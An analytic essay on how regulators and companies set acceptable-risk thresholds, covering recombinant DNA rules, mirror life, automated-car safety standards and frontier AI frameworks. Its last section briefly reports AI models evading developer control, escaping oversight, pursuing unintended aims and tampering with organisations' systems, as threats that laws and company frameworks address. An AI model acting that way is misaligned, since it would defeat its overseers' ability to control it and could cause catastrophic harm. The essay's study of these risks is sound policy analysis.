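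A promise to review a limit is of little use without a procedure for changing it. The 1976 guidelines promised a review at least once a year, but the first substantial relaxation came 18 months after the Falmouth meeting. NIH held public hearings, issued two sets of proposals and received 170 responses to the second. The 1978 version added a procedure for amendments, and NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months.

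### What a clean record can prove

This record is harder to interpret because the guidelines were in force while researchers built it up. The public could be harmed only if an organism escaped and then caused injury. A record without injuries puts an upper limit on the estimated chance of both happening together, but we cannot tell from it which of the two was unlikely.

Suppose laboratories do a million experiments and nobody is hurt. By the rule of three, the chance of harm per experiment is below about 3 in a million. If organisms escape from 1 experiment in 10,000, there have been about 100 escapes, and the chance that an escape causes harm could still be as high as 3%. If organisms escape from only 1 experiment in a million, there has been about one escape, and the record is nearly useless for judging what would happen without containment.

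So the early record supported continuing the work under the same rules but gave little reason to relax them. The K-12 evidence and the polyoma experiments were more relevant to relaxing the rules because they concerned what the organisms could do if they escaped. Experience became more informative as NIH lowered containment, since any harmful organisms would have had more chances to escape.

The record's value as evidence also depends on whether anyone would have noticed harm. Doctors might quickly spot an outbreak of a strange infection, but not a few extra cancers twenty years later. And the record covers only the experiments that people did, so it is no evidence that cloning botulinum toxin would have been safe in an ordinary laboratory.

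### Three readings of Asilomar

Supporters regard Asilomar as a model of precaution under ignorance. Scientists stopped work before anyone was hurt, resumed it under strict rules, and relaxed the rules as they learned more. They also decided to design weaker hosts, which reduced the danger itself rather than just containing it. This approach is close to the middle course of allowing limited use before wider use. Much of Wildavsky's complaint about "trial without error" doesn't apply to it, because most research could go ahead.

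Critics of the rules say scientists burdened research to prevent an imaginary danger. Researchers had to find or build special laboratories, and some had to wait for approved hosts. Talbot himself concludes that scientists initially overestimated the hazards. But that does not show the caution was unreasonable in 1975, when much of the reassuring evidence did not yet exist. The rules also did not stop progress for long. By 1983 researchers had used bacteria to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and NIH had approved large-scale production of all three. The critics' case is stronger for the period after Falmouth, when experts had agreed that K-12 was harmless but the 1976 rules still applied.

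Others object that scientists kept the question too narrow. During the Asilomar conference, a group called Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and demanded public participation. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. Both the conference and the guidelines dealt mainly with accidents. In its impact statement, NIH left the ethics of altering human heredity to future debate and called discussion of sabotage "hypothetical and difficult". The NRC later excluded sabotage from its reactor safety goals too, though for lack of data.

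The public had a say in some places. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the issue. Its members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. Public participation might therefore not have changed the laboratory rules much, although the board was also asked mainly about safety.

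Leaving out deliberate misuse was more serious. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it considered the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention broad enough to cover such work. This reading was legally reasonable, but the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, was secretly using genetic engineering in a large weapons programme. An extra clause in American research guidelines would not have stopped that programme, but a good safety record in American laboratories was no evidence that the danger of deliberate misuse was small.

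### The 2025 meeting and mirror life

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy convened them, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The organisers invited a wider range of people than in 1975, including artists and members of civil society groups. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of genetic engineering, still describes it as a closed event with selected participants.

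The participants agreed that mirror life was a threat. The proteins in every known organism consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it. Nobody had made one at the time of the meeting. In December 2024, 38 scientists had warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe. Scientists discussed the risks again at the *Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life* in June 2025.

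At the 1975 conference, researchers mostly discussed how to contain organisms they could already make, whereas the proposal on mirror life is to avoid making the organism at all. The case for a ban is stronger here than it was for most recombinant DNA work, because an escape might be irreversible and researchers would give up little. Chemists can make individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs, without making a living cell. They can also study how immune systems respond to those molecules, which gives some evidence about the danger without creating it. But a ban is harder to revise than a containment rule, because nobody will gain experience with the organism.

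The meeting's participants reached no consensus on several other subjects, including artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and research on dangerous pathogens. Biosafety Now, a critic, complains in its newsletter *spineless again* that participants could agree about a future threat but not about risky virus research that already exists. Agreement is easier when it does not restrict anyone's current work. In 1975, too, scientists argued most about the rules for their own experiments.

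Enforcement would also be harder now. In 1975 few laboratories could splice genes, and many depended on NIH funding. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that the work could be kept more or less under control because so few researchers were doing it. The tools have since become cheaper, easier to use and widely available.

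## Automated driving: safer than which human driver?

Regulators have mostly set the acceptable risk of automated cars by comparing them with human drivers. When a German government commission proposed this comparison in 2017, no company was running a driverless taxi service for the public. By June 2026, when Britain published its draft standard, driverless cars had covered well over 50 million miles in American cities, but nobody had deployed automated cars at scale in Britain.

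Almost everyone agrees that an automated car should be at least as safe as a human driver. The comparison gives regulators an accident record to work from, which the biologists at Asilomar did not have. But some people drive much better than others, and whether a car passes can depend on which drivers, roads and crashes the regulator picks.

### Choosing the benchmark

The best-known calculations use an American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. About 30% of American road deaths happen in crashes that involve a drunk driver. If drunk drivers account for 1% of the miles, the rate for everyone else is about 0.77. An automated car with a rate of 0.9 would then be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober one.

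The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three possible standards proposed by the Law Commissions, Britain's law reform bodies. An automated car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault in a crash, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied to the Law Commissions wanted automated cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

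The type of road also affects the comparison. A taxi that stays on city streets will have many minor collisions and few fatal ones, because traffic is slow. Comparing it with a national average that includes fast rural roads would make it look safer than it is on deaths and worse than it is on minor crashes.

Even counting crashes is difficult. American regulators estimate that drivers do not report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and about a third of those that injure someone. Companies that run automated cars have to report far more of theirs. Researchers who compare the two sets of reports directly will therefore underestimate how often people crash. They can adjust for the missing reports, but they have to rely on an estimate of how many there are.

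### Positive risk balance

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving concluded in 2017 that regulators should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm overall than the human driving they replace. The commission called this "a positive balance of risks", and it is now usually called a positive risk balance. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, say that people usually measure the balance in deaths, although a fuller version would include injuries and perhaps property damage.

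Automated driving could lower the average risk of death while raising it for some people. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Suppose 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 20 of them pedestrians. After the change, 50 people die, 40 of them pedestrians, and deaths among everyone else fall from 80 to 10. The overall balance is clearly positive, but the people who benefit are mostly inside vehicles, while pedestrians face twice the risk and may never have wanted the cars on their streets.

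A regulator could require a positive balance for each group separately. But pedestrians account for only a fifth of the deaths in this example, so showing that their risk had not risen would take about five times as many miles.

The balance also depends on what automated cars replace. Koopman and Widen point out that buses and trains are much safer than human-driven cars. If robotaxis were as safe as human-driven cars but drew passengers away from buses, total deaths could rise.

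### How many miles it takes

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were safe enough. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the cars would have to drive about 435 million miles.

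The answer depends on the country. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the same formula to a human rate of at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, and finds that the cars would have to drive about 750 million kilometres (465 million miles).

Showing a modest improvement is much harder, because the cars will have some fatal crashes and chance affects how many. Suppose automated cars really are 20% safer than people. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the automated cars about 99. The difference of 25 is roughly two and a half times the typical random variation in the smaller number, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence. The fleet of 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far.

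| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show parity | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A company can therefore learn about injuries and ordinary crashes fairly quickly. But it cannot assume that deaths will fall by the same proportion, since a car might avoid most low-speed collisions and still respond badly to a rare, dangerous situation at high speed.

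The RAND figures are most discouraging for cars only slightly safer than human drivers, because a large improvement takes far fewer miles to show than a small one. If automated cars had only a fifth of the human death rate, about 580 million miles would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

They also assume the car stays the same, but developers change the software often. After a major update, miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

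Koopman and Wagner consider a developer that has collected 100 million miles of road data, run 10 billion miles of simulation based on it, and driven 10 million test miles. Suppose there are 20 kinds of dangerous event, each happening once in 100 million miles. About seven of them will be missing from the data by chance, so the simulation will not include them. Together, those seven will occur about once every 14 million miles.

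Koopman and Wagner accept that developers will have to release cars before they have strong statistical evidence of safety. They want developers to begin with a reasonable expectation of safety, based on testing and sound engineering, and then monitor near misses closely so that they can correct problems before people die. They call this a "positive trust balance". The approach is practical when too few miles have been driven to provide statistical evidence, but it relies heavily on developers to report and fix problems that could delay their own products.

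### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, asked how many people would die if society waited for better cars. They simulated hundreds of futures, allowing automated cars either once they were 10% safer than the average human driver or only once they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all cases over the first 15 years or so. Over 30 years, waiting never saved lives overall, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

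Critics of delay in drug approval make the same argument, but cars have an additional reason for an early start because developers can use experience on the road to improve them. As a simplified example, suppose automated cars would do a tenth of the driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. Human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year over those miles. One government now allows cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, and another waits ten years for cars that are 90% safer.

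If developers learn nothing from early use, cars in the first country also take ten years to become 90% safer, and the early start saves 400 lives a year, or 4,000 in all. If experience on the road halves that time, the first country saves 400 lives a year for five years and 3,600 a year for the next five. That comes to 20,000, mostly because of the faster learning.

The usual reply is that early crashes can damage public trust. If a backlash delayed the 90% safer cars by two years, 7,200 more people would die in this example. Those deaths would outweigh the benefit of an early start if developers learned nothing from starting early, but not if they learned quickly. Nobody knows how large a backlash would be, and its size might depend less on the number of crashes than on whether a company seemed careless or dishonest.

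Kalra and Groves also assumed, as Koopman and Wagner note, that the cars' safety is known when they go on sale. But the earlier RAND study had shown how hard it is to know this. A car that seems 10% safer may be 20% more dangerous, and in the example it would cause 800 extra deaths a year until somebody noticed. The case for an early start is therefore stronger if the first fleets are small and the regulator can stop them quickly.

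### The European figure

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It gives a number for acceptable risk only in a footnote, which says that "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" of one death per 10 million hours of operation "could be considered" when such vehicles first go on the market. Manufacturers set their own criteria, and may use a different measure if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

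The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) says in its 2024 guidance that the number comes from combined EU road accident data and is only an example. It adds that the data do not reflect how well careful drivers perform, although under the regulation manufacturers are to take such drivers' performance into account where they can.

The guidance does not show the calculation, but the figure can be roughly checked against EU totals of about 20,000 road deaths a year and nearly 300 million motor vehicles. Deaths would average one per 10 million hours of driving if each vehicle were driven for about 670 hours a year, or nearly two hours a day. Most cars are probably driven less than that, so the indicative figure seems somewhat stricter than the current average.

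A limit per hour also allows more risk per mile at lower speeds. At 30 miles an hour, the indicative figure permits one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the American rate. For a shuttle that averages 10 miles an hour, it permits one death per 100 million miles, about the same as ordinary American driving.

A manufacturer relying on driving data alone would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it met the figure. According to the UK government, the regulation applied only to vehicles made in small series, with no more than 1,500 of each type a year. A fleet of 1,500 would have to run day and night for more than two years to accumulate that many hours. The cap limited how many people a mistake could hurt, but it also slowed the collection of evidence. In January 2026 a committee of member states approved a draft change to the regulation. Europalov quotes the draft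 as citing "substantial technological and regulatory developments" since 2022 in connection with large-scale use.

The JRC therefore suggests other kinds of evidence. Manufacturers can simulate dangerous situations and weight each by how often it occurs, or replay recorded journeys to see how new software would have behaved. They can also break a dangerous failure into several smaller ones that must happen together, and test each separately. This method needs far fewer miles, but only if the smaller failures are independent, the assumption that Butler and Finelli criticised in aviation.

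The regulation also sets specific tests that a car can pass or fail before it goes on sale. One concerns another vehicle that cuts in front. The car must avoid a crash if the time left before impact is more than

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the car's braking rate, ρ is the time it takes to start braking and τ is the time it takes to reach full force. For an ordinary automated car, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. If the other vehicle is 50 kilometres an hour slower, or 13.9 metres per second, the result is about 1.4 seconds. With less time than that, the regulation accepts that a crash may be unavoidable.

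An inspector can check this on a test track in an afternoon. But the test shows only how the car handles that situation, and nobody can list every situation a car will meet.

### "Competent and careful" in UN and German rules

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the human driver does something else. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) explain that the regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". According to Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, the regulation includes a mathematical model, proposed by Japan, of such a driver. Engineers use the model to decide which crashes a good driver could have prevented.

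A broader draft UN regulation on automated driving systems uses the same idea, requiring automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It also requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and report on its performance in use. In June 2026 Britain's Department for Transport expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

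This still leaves open how skilled a careful driver is. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding benchmark for lane-keeping systems, a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

German law uses several standards at once. Nolte and colleagues found one passage that forbids automated vehicles from adding significant danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic, and another that requires tests showing they are safer than human-driven ones. A third requires officials to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Taken literally, the third would ban every automated car, because no car or human driver could meet it.

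### Why Britain chose behaviours

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with them than they would otherwise be. The second aim could cover some effects that a comparison between drivers misses, such as passengers switching from buses to automated cars.

The transport secretary must write a statement of safety principles to guide decisions about which vehicles to allow. The draft of June 2026 has ten. Vehicles should, among other things:

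- follow traffic law and the Highway Code
- anticipate hazards
- behave predictably
- interact safely with pedestrians, cyclists and emergency services
- stay within the conditions they were designed for

Under another principle, automated vehicles should improve safety for everyone and not disproportionately increase the risk to any group. This would rule out Koopman and Widen's example, in which total deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double.

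The department chose behaviours because an official can test them before a vehicle goes on the road. People also tend to think of good driving in terms of behaviour. In public workshops, participants described a careful driver as someone who anticipates hazards and drives at a suitable speed, and they seldom mentioned crash statistics.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials would be too small to show in the short or medium term whether a vehicle met the target. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their collision records. Crash figures are also available only after a vehicle has been in use, which is too late to inform the decision to allow it.

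The first reason is strong. Britain has roughly 1,600 road deaths a year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or about 0.5 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that automated vehicles match even that average would take more than 600 million miles without a death. But the department could have set a target to apply once the fleet was large enough. Instead, the minister must report each year on whether automated vehicles are meeting the Act's two aims, with no number set in advance to define success or failure.

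Vehicles that behave like careful drivers may not have outcomes like those of careful drivers, though the draft assumes they will. Koopman and Wagner point out that a driving test for people is short because examiners can take a lot for granted. A 17-year-old who can park and check mirrors also knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. A computer may pass the same test without that knowledge, and nobody has an equivalent test of its judgement.

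The standard itself is also disputed. A companion document from the department, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier request for evidence. Some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard, because automated cars do not get tired or distracted and people expect more of machines. Industry respondents said that nobody had defined a higher standard and that one would conflict with the UN rules. The department agreed with the industry and argued that a stricter standard would delay the safety benefits.

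The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology industry body, supported the draft. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) was more doubtful, and did not accept that American safety results would necessarily hold on London's streets. Automated passenger services need consent from the city's transport authority, and the committee wants that authority to be able to license them itself. The ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026) says the government plans to put the final principles to Parliament in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the whole Act to be in force in the second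 half of 2027.

### Waymo's record

The best evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a 2025 peer-reviewed study, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven through January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and on the same types of road, in the same types of vehicle. This makes the comparison much fairer than one with a national average.

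Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%), and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (87% to 99%). The study found that pedestrians benefited too, with 92% fewer crashes that injured them. Crashes that injured cyclists and crashes that injured motorcyclists each fell by 82%.

A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which partly reflect who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 9 property damage claims and 2 injury claims. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26, so Waymo's claims were 88% and 92% lower. The injury figure is uncertain because there were only 2 claims, but the true reduction was probably at least 70%. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

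Waymo helped write both studies and supplied the mileage data. Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, questioned companies' safety claims when he gave evidence to the London committee. The results also come from one company, in cities it chose, so they are weak evidence about a competitor's cars or about icy roads. But the reductions are so large that reasonable changes to the human baseline would be unlikely to reverse them. Waymo has good evidence that its cars are safer than the average driver, as measured by injuries on the streets where it operates.

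There is less evidence that automated driving is safer than a careful human driver. In 2022 Waymo used reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona to simulate how its software and a model of a human who is never distracted or impaired would respond. The software avoided 12 of the 16 crashes (75%) and the model driver avoided 10 (62.5%). The difference is only two crashes, and Waymo designed the model driver.

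The 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the American average, about 0.6 deaths would be expected over that distance. One fatal crash involved a Waymo car. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's rate is 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles if that crash is counted, which is worse than the national average, and zero if it is left out. Because the higher rate is based on a single event, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 10. The rates are also not directly comparable, because the national figure counts each death once, while a count of vehicles involved can include the same death several times.

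Waymo has driven many more miles since then. If its cars cause far fewer deaths, the data could show this within several hundred million miles. Researchers would still have to decide which crashes to count, preferably before they look at the results.

### What a crash rate misses

In April 2023 Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

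California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. State officials said the cars were unsafe. They also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because they had not at first seen video of the dragging. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service.

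In crash statistics, this is one injury crash that another driver started. The statistics do not record that the car moved off without checking where an injured person was, or that the company was not open about it. Both were good reasons to stop the service, even if Cruise's cars were safer on average than human drivers.

Other failures involve no crash. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Some cars stop when their software cannot determine what to do, which avoids a collision but can block a fire engine. If a stopped car delays an ambulance and the patient dies as a result, the death does not appear in the car's record.

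Driverless cars can also fail together. A human driver's confusion affects one car, but every car in a fleet runs the same software and may rely on the same phone network. Koopman and Widen described a line of Cruise cars that stopped when a concert overloaded the network, and asked what would happen in a power cut. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. Waymo cars stopped at junctions across the city, and the company suspended its service.

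Also in December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported at least 19 such cases that school year. Nobody was hurt, so these cases would not have counted against a crash-rate target. Waymo had also recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 after collisions with gates and chains that were too minor to affect its injury rate.

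American safety regulators can act on such patterns because they look for specific defects rather than judging whether a car is safer overall than a human driver. Koopman and Widen would build this approach into the definition of safety. In their view, an automated car should have to satisfy a set of separate constraints. Low total risk would be one of them, but it could not make up for ignoring stop signs or shifting danger onto pedestrians.

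A constraint can sometimes lead to more deaths. Koopman and Widen imagine a study showing that rolling slowly through stop signs at empty intersections prevents rear-end collisions, and they expect people would still reject a car that did it. A regulator who required full stops would then be accepting some extra crashes to keep cars within the law. That may be the right choice, since pedestrians rely on cars to stop, but regulators cannot determine that by comparing crash rates.

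## The risk thresholds now written for frontier AI

Regulators could compare automated cars with human drivers, but frontier AI has no comparable accident record. The systems that count as frontier also change as models improve. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies and governments jointly promised to set limits for these systems. Many millions of people had used chatbots by then, but there was no experience of the harms that mattered most, such as someone killing thousands of people with a biological weapon designed with AI, or a system escaping its developer's control and doing great damage.

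At Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that the commitments let companies define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore keep its commitment without stating what probability of disaster it would accept.

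### Compute, capability and risk

The simplest kind of threshold is based on the number of operations (individual calculations) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on its developer. Engineers usually estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.

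The main advantage of a threshold based on training compute is that developers can work out how much computing they will use before training starts. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount. Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a stated ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards or a halt. Developers can test for the ability, at least roughly, but the test does not show how much harm would follow. A risk threshold limits the chance of the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone malicious acquires a biological weapon. They think companies routinely accept such risks without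 deciding how much risk is too much.

### From a risk limit to a test score

A company can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold if it has a model of how the harm would happen.

Suppose a regulator decides that an AI system may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. An analyst assumes that ten groups a year attempt such an attack. Each group needs a workable plan, and must then obtain the materials, grow the organism and release it. Without the AI system, 2% of groups would produce a workable plan, and 1 in 1,000 of those would complete the remaining steps.

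If the system raises the share of groups with a workable plan to q, the added risk per year is

10 × (q − 0.02) × 1/1,000

This reaches 1 in 10,000 when q is 3%, so the system exceeds the limit once it gives a workable plan to more than one extra group in a hundred.

Evaluators cannot observe q directly, so the company needs a test, such as an exam on laboratory problems. The company could ask biologists what score would correspond to a q of 3%. If they say 60%, it could set the trigger, called the capability threshold, at 50% to leave a margin for error.

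The same calculation shows how good the safeguards must be. A later system that raised q to 20% would add 18 in 10,000 to the annual risk, 18 times the limit. If filters and account checks blocked 95% of the dangerous help, the added risk would fall to 0.9 in 10,000, just under the limit.

The regulator's limit is a value judgement. The other inputs are factual, but analysts have little evidence for most of them beyond expert opinion. The permitted q falls from 3% to 2.1% if 100 groups try each year instead of ten, and rises to 12% if groups with a workable plan succeed only 1 time in 10,000. The least certain step may be the biologists' estimate of what an exam score means for a real attacker.

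The analyst also has to choose a baseline. The limit in this example applies to marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do. If each new model is compared with the one before it, ten successive models could each raise q by one percentage point and pass. Together they would raise it from 2% to 12%, adding ten times the risk the limit allows. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this problem for biological weapons by comparing the company's models with the tools available in 2021.

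### What the law requires

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires developers to set criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and to go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria. For each main risk, they must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk, and they must leave a safety margin.

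The code therefore requires every company that signs it to set a limit, but lets the company choose the level. Signing is voluntary, although a developer that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

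Under California's law SB 53, signed in September 2025, an incident counts as a catastrophe if a frontier model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed in one of several listed ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

California's SB 53 says a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", but it does not say what probability would be too high. It requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use and follow their own published frameworks. The state can fine developers for violating those frameworks, so a lax threshold could be easier to comply with than a strict one.

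New York's legislature came closer to limiting the probability of harm. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December in return for amendments that dropped the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. "Unreasonable" is vague, but courts have long experience of interpreting it, and the standard would have applied to the release rather than to the company's documents.

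The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

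### The companies' own thresholds

Governments mostly leave developers to set the level of acceptable risk, so most of the detail is in the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds. The table shows how they defined two of the most important thresholds in 2025, and when each company first treated the biological threshold as reached or close.

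| Company | Help with biological weapons | Reached or close | Speed of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background | May 2025, as a precaution | Two years of past progress in one year |
| OpenAI | Helps novices create known biological threats | July 2025, as a precaution | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
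| Google DeepMind | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | August 2025, early warning only | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate |

The numerical thresholds concern the speed of research, and none gives the probability that faster research will hurt anyone. The biological thresholds use words such as "significantly" instead of numbers, so the company has to judge whether a model has crossed them.

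The companies and the law also differ in how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but could fall below OpenAI's threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards before they were sure that a model had reached their biological thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the threshold. This is the reverse of how drug regulators usually work, since uncertainty was treated as a reason for safeguards even though nobody had shown the product to be dangerous.

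In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The day before, in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that the model itself probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast gives more time to prepare, but outsiders cannot check the forecast against a test score.

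Anthropic also publishes judgements about risk, mostly in words. The contents pages of its *Risk Report* (2026) outline an argument about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument includes the claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it. If those phrases mean 1% and 60%, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 0.4%, or 1 in 250. If "very unlikely" means 5% and the other figure stays the same, the risk is 1 in 50. Both readings are reasonable, and a regulator might well accept the lower risk but reject the higher one.

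The ratings can change with experience. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent security incidents involving its own models. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries very rarely define risk thresholds in words alone.

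### Changing the thresholds

Companies have sometimes revised their frameworks as their models approached the limits. About a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that was about to apply, so that it no longer covered theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a promise not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards with a weaker one that depends partly on what its competitors do. Its August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

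In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main categories of severe risk. It also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Thresholds written in 2023 were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and a company that never revised them would end up enforcing bad rules. The National Institutes of Health also relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines repeatedly, but only after new evidence and public hearings. AI companies revise their own thresholds under commercial pressure, and they benefit directly if the new ones are looser.

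*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how, in established risk management, an organisation usually decides what risk is acceptable before estimating the risk and comparing the two. If the organisation changes its criteria after seeing the estimate, the comparison is much less useful. Keeping to this order is difficult when the next model's abilities are uncertain, but a company that changes its criteria could still publicly explain why and have someone else approve the change.

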